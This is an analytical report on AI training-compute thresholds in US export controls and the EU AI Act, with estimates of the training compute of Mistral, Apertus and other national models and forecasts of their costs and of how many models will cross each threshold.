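For a few months, American export policy combined controls on chips with a training-compute threshold. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule let 18 close allies, including South Korea and France, import chips almost freely. Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Switzerland, were each limited to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, though companies that passed a security review could import more. The 35,000 GB300s later approved for HUMAIN equal about 87,500 H100s by 16-bit speed, which is more than the standard limit for all of Saudi Arabia.

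The rule also controlled exports of model weights (trained parameters) from models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those trained abroad on American chips. If HUMAIN had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in Riyadh, it could have needed American permission to send a copy to another country, although no American had worked on the model. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less capable than the best open one. The second exemption created a moving threshold, because each stronger open-weight release would have freed more closed models from control.

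The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, two days before companies had to comply. Its officials argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend the countries in the lower group. The announcement came a day after HUMAIN's launch, during the week of President Trump's visit to the Gulf. Since then, officials have negotiated large Gulf purchases deal by deal, and the 10^26 limit on exporting weights has had no effect.

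### Chip licences beside training-compute rules

The surviving chip controls and the training-compute laws can apply to the same company for unrelated reasons.

| | US chip licence | Training-compute rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Speed of the chip and the country it goes to | FLOP used to train one model |
| Who has duties | The exporter and, through the conditions, the buyer | The model's developer |
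| When they begin | Before the chips ship | Before or after training, depending on the law |
| Who enforces | The US Bureau of Industry and Security | The authority named in each law, such as the European Commission |
| After a breach | Fines, prison, loss of the licence and of future chips | Mainly fines; the EU can also restrict the model |

HUMAIN needs a license for its American chips even if it trains nothing larger than ALLaM, while a South Korean company could train a model a hundred times larger without applying for one. Falling chip prices bring more developers up to the compute thresholds but do not loosen the chip controls. Faster chips score higher under the American formula and use up an allowance sooner if the government measures it by computing power.

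The penalties differ too. American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. HUMAIN's chip loan implies a price of about $27,000 per chip, which makes 35,000 chips worth nearly $1 billion, so a violation involving all of them could bring a fine of almost $2 billion. Losing access to new chips would probably hurt HUMAIN more. It has approval for only about 6 percent as many chips as it announced with Nvidia, and it will need further US approval for any of the rest it wants to install in Saudi Arabia.

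## France and Switzerland: European models near the EU's upper threshold

French and Swiss developers can buy American AI chips without the licences that Saudi Arabia needs, so the size of their training runs matters more than where their chips come from. Developers in both countries have trained models close to the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the French company Mistral AI has probably crossed it.

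Mistral is a private company, but the French state supports it by buying from it. Davies (2025) reported that Mistral had contracts with the French government, and Forkast lists the French military among its clients. Chatham House notes that Mistral criticizes the "religious" obsession with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human reasoning) while promoting itself as a frontier company.

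### Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2

Mistral may have crossed the threshold before the AI Act was in force. In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, guessed that the first Mistral Large had cost more than $10 million to train. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), he predicted that the EU's threshold would therefore catch more companies than regulators expected. Epoch AI later estimated the model's training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its training cost and the prices of the cloud company Scaleway. That is 10 percent above the threshold, too small a margin for such a rough method to show whether the model crossed it.

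Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It labels the estimate "low-precision" and based it on the first model's details, information about the training cluster, and benchmark scores. To estimate compute from scores, Epoch AI plots results against compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the amount that matches the new model's results. In tests on models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the Mistral Large 2 figure is an overestimate of that size, the true total is 9.5 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The method has already put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the wrong side of the threshold, estimating 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that took 7.9 × 10^24.

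Mistral Large 2 is a dense model with 123 billion parameters, so it would have needed 13.6 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's compute estimate implies that Mistral used about 28 trillion. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens that year, and a similar amount would have taken Mistral Large 2 over the threshold, though by less than Epoch AI estimates. The model's training compute was probably above 10^25 FLOP, but considerable doubt remains.

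### Large 3 and Large 4

Mistral then switched its largest models to a mixture-of-experts design. Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters but only 41 billion active, a third as many as Large 2. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At 40 percent utilization, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 96 days and 41 trillion training tokens. That would be a very large amount of text, so Large 3 is probably below the threshold.

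Large 4 is more likely to be above it. The model came out as a preview on October 6, 2026, with 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centers. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, rounds this to 4,000 chips and gives the length of the run as roughly two months. Assuming 60 days, a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40 percent utilization, the hardware method gives:

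3,800 × (5.18 × 10^6 seconds) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Mistral's run would have stayed under the threshold only if utilization was about 20 percent or lower. Utilization that low is possible, since SK Telecom's B200s averaged about 5.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s while training A.X K2. At that speed, the run would have used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the threshold.

The architecture method also suggests a lower total. Large 4 would have needed 34 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and 67 trillion to reach 2.0 × 10^25. Alibaba has trained models on 36 trillion, so the first amount is realistic, but the second would be very unusual. Some of the two months may also have been spent on reinforcement learning, where chips usually run well below their peak because they spend much of their time generating the model's attempts. Training Large 4 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP,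 but less than the hardware estimate suggests.

After the preview, Mistral trained the model for three more weeks with reinforcement learning before releasing the weights in late October. Its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line, rose from 28 to 41 percent. If all 3,800 chips did this work at 10 percent utilization, they added 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to the total. A model just under the threshold at its preview could have crossed it before the final release.

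Even if Large 4 did cross the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, it is still some way behind the leading models. In blind comparisons of programming answers, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to it 78 percent of the time. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that EU governments wanted.

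Mistral has the hardware to train models with much more compute. Its data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, has 13,800 GB300 chips, according to Forkast. At 40 percent utilization, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in 84 days, enough to reach the South Korean and American thresholds. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Franzen that larger models would follow. Mistral aims to have 1 gigawatt of capacity across the EU by 2030.

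### What Mistral has signed and published

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models on July 10, 2025. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission expects this to take less paperwork than proving compliance another way. Mistral signed that month, according to Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*.

Mistral also has a public legal site that classifies its models and offers some of their documentation for download. Mistral labels Large 3, Medium 3, Medium 3.1 and Medium 3.5 each a "General Purpose AI Model". The other label, "Specialized Model", appears on Mistral's *Leanstral* page for a version of Small 4. The label on Large 3 fits the estimate above but doesn't prove that the model is below 10^25, because systemic-risk models are general-purpose models too.

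The public learns little about compute from these documents. For a small model, Ministral 3 3B, Mistral (2026) published the summary of training content that the AI Act requires. It gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillions tokens", the highest of three size bands. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, like Large 4, training on 11 trillion tokens would take 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP and training on 60 trillion would take 1.8 × 10^25. Both token counts fall in the same band, so such a summary can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

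Mistral last updated that summary on July 31, 2026, two days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, reviewed it four days later. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) scored the clarity of the summary's general information at 62 out of 100. For an earlier and larger model, Medium 3, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* found no public figure for training compute, the length of the run, the number of chips or the amount of data. Regulators can request unpublished figures, so Mistral may be meeting its legal duties even though outsiders have to guess these numbers.

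Mistral Large 2 may be retired before it has to meet the newer rules. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. ChangeRadar's *Mistral* lists May 31, 2026 as the scheduled retirement date for Large 2.1, the model's last update, and Medium 3.5 as its replacement. Mistral was replacing several smaller models at about the same time, so the retirement is more likely to be ordinary turnover than a response to the AI Act.

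Mistral held back Large 4's weights for three weeks while cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities tested a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities. This resembles the testing that the EU requires for systemic-risk models. But Mistral presented it as preparation for an open release, and a company selling a cybersecurity model would have good reason to run such tests even if the law didn't require them.

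### Apertus: 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP on a public supercomputer

The public technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed Switzerland's main model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. Chatham House describes it as an attempt to provide a public model that outsiders can audit, without relying on foreign companies.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe two dense models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which covered 1,811 languages. For the larger model, the architecture method gives:

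6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Attention adds about 4 percent to this estimate for every 4,096 tokens of sequence length. The team used its longest sequences, of up to 65,536 tokens, only in a separate phase, so the true total should be only slightly higher.

The team used up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips on Alps, the national supercomputer in Lugano. Each chip is about as fast as an H100. At 40 percent utilization, 4,096 of them would take 45 days to perform 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 71 days to reach 10^25. At 20 percent, both would take twice as long. The architecture estimate is more reliable here because the hardware estimate depends on how long all 4,096 chips were working.

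The table's figures for the first two Mistral models come from Epoch AI. The range for Large 3 assumes a training run of 60 to 100 days at 40 percent utilization. For Large 4, the low end is based on SK Telecom's speed per chip, and the high end assumes 50 percent utilization.

| Model | Year | Parameters: total / active (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Factor to 10^25 | Factor to 10^26 |
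|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2024 | Not found | Not found | 1.1 × 10^25 | Possibly crossed | 9.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 123 / 123 | Not found | 2.1 × 10^25 | Probably crossed | 4.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 675 / 41 | Not found | 6.2 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 10 to 16 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1,000 / 49 | Not found | 1.0 to 2.5 × 10^25 | Probably crossed | 4 to 10 |
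| Apertus 8B | 2025 | 8 / 8 | 15 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14 | 139 |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 70 / 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 | 16 |

Better methods may have kept Apertus below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In experiments with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the team's changes to the architecture and training procedure improved efficiency by 30 to 40 percent. If this means that the new methods need that much less compute for the same result, and if the saving holds at 70 billion parameters, an equally capable model trained with the older methods would have needed between 9.0 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

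### How the Swiss team designed for EU law

Switzerland is outside the EU, but the AI Act still covers Apertus, which was trained with well over 10^23 FLOP and is available for anyone in Europe to download. Hernández-Cano and colleagues designed their data filtering to meet the Act's data provisions, and two of the project's advisers came from the Swiss law firm Vischer.

Most of this work happened before training. The team used only openly available text and removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling through robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs what they may collect. The team checked these files in January 2025 and applied the opt-outs to older copies of the web as well. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, the team also removed its articles collected in 2019. Other filters removed personal information and toxic text, and the team excluded fine-tuning data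 whose licences were too restrictive.

The team also changed the training method to keep the model from reproducing its sources. The technique, called the Goldfish objective, leaves out some tokens when calculating the model's error. The model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage, so its output tends to depart from the original when someone tries to make it recite the text. In the team's tests, this worked even for passages the model had seen 128 times. The technique doesn't change the FLOP count, because the model still processes the omitted tokens.

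The Apertus team released the model's weights, the training code, the scripts for rebuilding the dataset and copies of the model from different points in training. A regulator could use these to check what went into Apertus without relying on the developers' word. By contrast, the European Open Source AI Index found no training code for Mistral Large 3 and no information on its training data.

Mistral has also been accused of training Large 3 on thousands of copyrighted works and disregarding their owners' opt-outs, according to an AI-generated summary from the OECD, *Mistral AI Accused of Massive Copyright Infringement in Model Training* (2026). The OECD doesn't endorse the accusation. The Swiss team can answer such a complaint by pointing to its data, but Mistral would have to reveal what it treats as a trade secret to do so.

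### Whether anyone stayed below 10^25 on purpose

There is no known evidence that either developer kept a training run below a threshold to avoid regulation. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list lawful data, wide language coverage and openness as goals for Apertus, but not a limit on compute. Mistral followed Large 3 with a model that probably used more compute.

Apertus 70B and the UAE's K2-V2 both used about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, but this similarity need not mean that their developers were trying to stay below the EU's threshold. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, before the AI Act entered into force, had the same number of parameters and trained on about the same amount of text. Later teams had good reason to copy a size and token count that were known to work, and a limited supply of chips could have kept them from using more compute.

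Stronger evidence would be an internal plan that named the threshold, or a run that a developer stopped early despite having the chips and data to continue. Neither is likely to become public. A developer could also stay below 10^25 by activating fewer parameters for each token, which makes a model cheaper to run. Mistral Large 3 activates fewer parameters per token than Large 2, but it is impossible to tell from the published figures whether regulation played any part in that change.

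## When national programs would cross each threshold

Of the six countries, only France has a developer that has probably trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, and none has a known model above 10^26. To cross a threshold, a program needs enough chips, enough money for the run, and a developer that wants a model that large. A program can have one without the others. India's BharatGen, for example, has enough chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP but plans to spend a year building a research community before it attempts a very large model.

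### What a run costs

Nvidia's B200 has a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilization it delivers 0.9 × 10^15, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes:

10^25 ÷ (0.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.1 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 3.1 million chip-hours

That is 129 days on 1,000 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as many chip-hours, or 129 days on 10,000 chips.

The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks what cloud companies charge for chips, and its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the B200 at $3.68 an hour in April 2026. At that price, 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million and 10^26 FLOP about $114 million. The older H100 rents for $2.82 an hour, but reaching 10^25 FLOP on it takes 6.9 million hours and so costs $20 million.

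Both estimates are higher than the $7 million that Heim and Koessler calculated in 2024 from an optimistic rent. Rents have not fallen steadily since then. The H100 index dropped from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then barely moved until the following March. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* has since described a sudden surplus. A $1 difference in the hourly B200 rent changes the cost of a 10^26 run by $31 million.

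The chip-hour figure covers a single run that works the first time. It leaves out staff, data, experiments and failed runs, which can cost far more than the run. The four ALLaM models in the Saudi data authority's paper account for only a fifth to a quarter of the computing it reported. If the final run is a fifth of all the compute a developer uses, the computing bill rises to about $57 million for a 10^25 model and $570 million for a 10^26 model. Low utilization raises the bill further. SK Telecom's B200s averaged 5.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s while training A.X K2, and at that speed the 10^26 model would cost nearly $1 billion, before salaries and data.

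### How quickly computation gets cheaper

Epoch AI estimates that the peak performance bought by an average dollar spent on AI chips grew by about 49 percent a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent). The price of a fixed amount of computation therefore fell by about a third a year on average. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

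The average covers all chips sold, including ones that Google and Amazon make for themselves at cost, so a national program that buys from Nvidia might see a different rate. In practice the difference is small. Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025 gave 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as its H100 in early 2023, a gain of 47 percent a year.

If rents fall at the same rate as chip prices, the costs above develop as follows, in 2026 dollars.

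| April of | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Range for 10^26, from the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $11 million | $114 million | |
| 2027 | $7.6 million | $76 million | $68 to $84 million |
| 2028 | $5.1 million | $51 million | $41 to $61 million |
| 2029 | $3.4 million | $34 million | $25 to $45 million |
| 2030 | $2.3 million | $23 million | $15 to $33 million |

Rents may fall more slowly than this, because they also cover electricity, buildings and the cloud company's margin.

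The same rate can be used to calculate when each program would reach the thresholds through cheaper chips alone. Suppose a developer spends as much on its next large run as on its last one, and puts all the savings into more computation. The next table gives the number of years from the listed model's release until such a run would reach each threshold. For South Korea it uses A.X K2, because K-EXAONE 2.0's total combines the training of two models.

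| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Years to 10^25 | Years to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 (France) | 1.0 to 2.5 × 10^25 | Probably crossed | 3.5 to 5.8 |
| K2-V2 (UAE) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| A.X K2 (South Korea) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| ALLaM 34B (Saudi Arabia) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 5.6 | 11.4 |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 7.4 × 10^23 | 6.5 | 12.3 |

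At this rate, the price takes almost six years to fall tenfold. On a constant budget, the developers of K2-V2 and Apertus would reach 10^25 around now, but no national program would reach 10^26 before 2030. Any program that gets there sooner will have done so mainly by spending more, as the largest developers did. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, far faster than chips have improved.

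Training compute in the national programs has so far grown more slowly than chip performance per dollar. Mistral Large 4 used at most 2.3 times as much compute as the first Mistral Large, released more than two and a half years earlier, while chip performance per dollar nearly tripled. The compute used in the largest Emirati training run grew 1.7-fold over more than two years, and SK Telecom's second model used slightly less compute than its first.

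### Why the price of a benchmark score is the wrong measure

Other studies find much faster price falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI reports falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. If the cost of a training run fell tenfold a year, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $1 million in April 2028 instead of $51 million, and almost any start-up could afford it.

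The benchmark studies measure the cost of reaching a given score, which is the price of each operation multiplied by the number of operations needed. Developers keep reducing that number with better training data, smaller models and more efficient designs. A training-compute threshold fixes the number of operations, so the cost of reaching it depends only on their price. Another difference is that the studies measure the cost of running a finished model on a test, whereas the thresholds apply to training.

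The price of renting chips and the price of using AI models can move in opposite directions. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rents rose in 2026 while the prices AI companies charge per token plunged because of cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that saw only the token prices might conclude that large training runs were also getting cheaper.

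When the computation needed to reach a given score falls quickly, a national program has less reason to cross a threshold. If last year's best score takes a tenth of the computation this year, a program content to stay a year behind can shrink its training runs instead of enlarging them.

### Chips, money and plans

The next table shows how long the best-documented cluster in each country would take to reach each threshold if its owner used the whole cluster for one training run at 40 percent utilization.

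| Country | Cluster | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 | Known plan for a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 13,800 GB300s at Mistral | 8 | 84 | Larger models promised |
| Saudi Arabia | 6,000 B300s due from late 2026 | 19 | 193 | None known |
| UAE | 80,000 GB300s, estimated for Stargate's first phase | 1.4 | 14 | None known |
| South Korea | 1,000 B200s, probably for each team | 129 | 1,286 | Frontier program from March 2027 |
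| India | 4,096 H100s at Sarvam | 71 | 706 | Sarvam's trillion-parameter model |
| Switzerland | 4,096 GH200s used for Apertus | 71 | 706 | None known |

France is the most likely to reach 10^26 first. Mistral has the chips, and its chief scientist has said that larger models will follow. But Mistral also uses those chips to serve customers, and reaching 10^26 would take up the whole cluster for 84 days, which is a long time to divert it from that work. A model above 10^26 in 2027 or 2028 seems plausible.

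South Korea's current contest will probably end below 10^25 FLOP. The third stage lasts about six months, and 1,000 B200s running at the speed SK Telecom got from its own would need 223 days to reach that threshold. LG AI Research could come closer by enlarging K-EXAONE 2.0 again. Seventy days on 1,000 B200s at 40 percent utilization would add 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP to the 3.3 to 5.0 × 10^24 already used to train the model, for a total of 8.7 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25.

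The frontier program, by contrast, could afford a 10^26 run. Renting the compute would take less than 4 percent of its 4.7 trillion won, and even the pessimistic estimate of $1 billion would take only about a third. With 10,000 B200s at SK Telecom's speed, the run would last more than seven months. Since the program starts in March 2027, it is unlikely to finish a model trained at that scale before 2028.

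In India, money limits individual developers more than it limits the government. At the ₹140 an hour that suppliers charge for an H100, 10^25 FLOP costs about ₹97 crore ($11 million), under 1 percent of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. A 10^26 run would cost about ₹970 crore, which is 9 percent of the Mission's budget but nearly all of BharatGen's funding. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model is the most likely to pass 10^25, but probably only if Sarvam trains it on about 40 percent more text than it used for its current largest model.

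The Gulf states have the money and will soon have the chips, but they have not announced a model that needs them. Renting the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run costs less than a thousandth of the UAE's reported AI spending since 2024. MBZUAI already has a design and enough text to train a successor to K2-V2 that crosses 10^25 FLOP whenever it chooses.

Saudi Arabia may already have crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold with Metabrain, a model from the state oil company Aramco that is not part of the ALLaM family. Epoch AI estimates that training Metabrain took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about ten times as much as the 34-billion-parameter ALLaM, which would make it the largest known Saudi training run. Epoch AI calculated this from the number of parameters and the amount of data, and labels the estimate "low-precision". The estimate is only 10 percent above the threshold, so the true figure could easily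 be below it, and would be far below it if the model activates only some of its parameters for each token.

The main resource the Swiss developers would use is time on a public supercomputer. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take ten weeks on the 4,096 chips they used for Apertus, an allocation that a national research center could plausibly grant. Reaching 10^26 would take almost two years, so they would need a larger share of the machine or a new machine.

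### Why a program may never cross

An ambitious program with chips and money can still stay below a threshold, because developers have several ways to improve a model without a larger training run. The most common is a mixture-of-experts design. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 30 billion of them active, would have to train on 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is more tokens than any developer in the six countries is known to have used.

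The limited supply of text makes 10^26 even harder to reach. Alibaba has trained models on 36 trillion tokens, and few developers have used more. With that much text, a model would need 463 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 in pre-training, over nine times as many as Mistral Large 4. Such a model would be slow and expensive to run. A developer could instead reuse its text several times or use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, which depends less on new text than on problems and a way to score the answers. Reinforcement learning is probably the easier way for a national program to reach 10^26, if that compute counts toward the threshold.

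Whether upcycling takes a program past a threshold depends on how the rule counts training compute. If the rule counts only new training, a developer could keep enlarging one model for years while keeping each step below the limit. If the rule counts cumulative compute, the total rises with every generation, and a program could cross 10^25 FLOP without ever doing a training run of that size.

In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Several national models have learned this way from American and Chinese open-weight models. As those open-weight models improve, a national program can gain more from a training run of the same size.

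Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for any given ability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates of this progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.1 × 10^25 two years from now at the slowest rate, and 3.6 × 10^24, less than K2-V2 used, at the fastest. Whether a program that aims to match today's best models would cross 10^25 therefore depends on a rate that researchers can't measure to within a factor of two.

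None of this forces a developer to stay small. The largest American developers have used the same algorithms to get more out of ever larger training runs. National programs have less reason to train larger models if their users don't need the strongest one. Phillips quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, who finds that the businesses using AI most are slowing their spending on it fastest, because cheap models now do much of the work. That fits with BharatGen's doubts about whether most customers need a very large model.

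### Whether compute still indicates risk

These methods are also the basis of the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the Canadian developer Cohere, argued in her 2024 paper that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models regularly overtake larger, older ones. Better data, distillation and extra computation at inference all improve a model's abilities while adding little or nothing to its training compute. A threshold based on one generation of models would therefore soon become a poor way to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. She wanted thresholds to change over time and regulators to combine them with other measures of risk.

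Results from the national models support much of this. A.X K2 scored more than three times as high as A.X K1 on Humanity's Last Exam with slightly less compute. When Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, it leaves out older, less efficient models because the relationship between scores and compute has since shifted. It doesn't use this method for reasoning models, which use extra computation at inference.

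Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold only has to be a first filter, which is a good answer for models the filter catches unnecessarily. If Mistral Large 4 turns out to be harmless, testing will show that, and the mistake will have led only to some unnecessary testing.

When compute serves as a first filter, nobody examines a model below the threshold, however capable it is, unless the rule has some other way to cover it. If 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP is enough in 2028 to train a model with abilities that take 10^26 FLOP today, a national program could release such a model without crossing a 10^25 threshold. The case for compute as a first filter is therefore strongest when officials can also designate models by their abilities.

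Training compute is still a useful proxy for capability when regulators compare models that differ greatly in compute. The leading models used roughly a thousand times as much as the largest Indian ones and are far more capable. The proxy is weakest when the difference is within a factor of about ten, and most of the national models near 10^25 FLOP are within that range.

### How many models will be above the thresholds

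In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models worldwide will exceed each threshold up to 2028. They started with the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates (3.4-fold and 6.3-fold). They assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that.

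They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern in Epoch AI's database of notable models from 2017 to 2023. In those years, models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. The size of the largest model was uncertain, so they varied its share of the year's training compute from about 5 to 50 percent and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table shows the median total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent interval in parentheses.

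| Threshold (FLOP) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 117 (76 to 201) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 47 (27 to 81) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0 to 5) | 10 (1 to 20) | 27 (9 to 56) |

Epoch AI's counts of models above 10^25 fit the forecast so far. The simulation gives 23 at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. Its list of individual models, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33, plus 22 more that it could not rule out. That is already within the forecast range of 32 to 64 for the end of 2025. The 10^26 forecast is harder to check. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have a figure above that amount, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 figure "speculative". Several other models have no figure.

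In May 2025, Epoch AI used investment in the largest training runs to project that there would be about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. It expected over 200 by 2030, with a range from about 60 to about 500 depending on investment and the number of developers. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

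That database also omits many relevant models because Epoch AI includes only notable ones, such as those that are widely cited, widely used or expensive to train. In 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. Models far below the frontier are the most likely to be left out. The largest models now use about 10^27 FLOP, so a national model at 10^25 uses a hundredth as much compute and can easily go uncounted. The true number of models above the EU's threshold may therefore be nearer the top of the forecast range.

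The counts also differ from the number of models that any law covers. EU law does not cover a model that its developer offers only in China, and Kumar and Manning did not count companies that modify someone else's model. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 30 come from American and Chinese companies, and the other three are Metabrain and two Mistral models.

### Why a fixed threshold catches followers

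The distribution of model sizes in Kumar and Manning's forecast explains why fixed thresholds catch more models each year. If the models in each tenfold size range receive ten times as much total compute as those in the range below, each range contains about the same number of models. In the forecast, developers release about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. A threshold therefore catches about 15 new models a year when the largest model is ten times above it, and about 30 when the largest is a hundred times above it, as is now the case for the 10^25 threshold.

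The additional models are further from the frontier. At the end of 2023, only four models had passed 10^25 FLOP, and all were among the largest in the world. Because frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, a developer can now pass the same threshold while about three years behind the frontier.

Kumar and Manning also tested moving thresholds, which cover every model trained with at least about 1/3, 1/10 or 1/32 of the compute of the largest model so far (within 0.5, 1 or 1.5 orders of magnitude). The median number of new models covered stays nearly constant from 2025 to 2028, at 6 to 8, 14 to 16 and 20 to 24 a year respectively.

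Applying them requires a figure for the largest model's training compute, which developers rarely publish. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while recent reports put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. The next table uses both figures.

| Moving threshold | Cutoff if the largest is 5 × 10^26 | Cutoff if the largest is 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
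| Within 1 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Within 1.5 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |

Almost every national model falls outside all of these thresholds. Mistral Large 4 would fall within the widest one only if the largest model is Grok 4 and Mistral Large 4's training compute is in the upper part of its estimated range. K2-V2 and Apertus are 1.9 to 2.2 orders of magnitude below the largest model, K-EXAONE 2.0 is 2.0 to 2.5 below, and the largest ALLaM and Sarvam models are about 3 below.

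The result would have been different a few years ago. When the Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023, the largest known model was GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Falcon had used about 18 percent as much, or 3.8 × 10^24. A moving threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest model would therefore have covered Falcon, even though it was well below the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25. Mistral Large 2 was within half an order of magnitude of the largest model in July 2024. Large 4 probably took a similar amount of compute, but by October 2026 that put it at least 1.3 orders of magnitude behind. Mistral has stayed above the EU's threshold while falling further behind the largest models.

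The largest models now have a training compute of about 10^27, so the South Korean and American thresholds of 10^26 currently work much like a moving threshold set at one-tenth of the largest models' training compute. If the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, that moving threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 within a year and 2.5 × 10^27 within two, while the legal thresholds would stay at 10^26.

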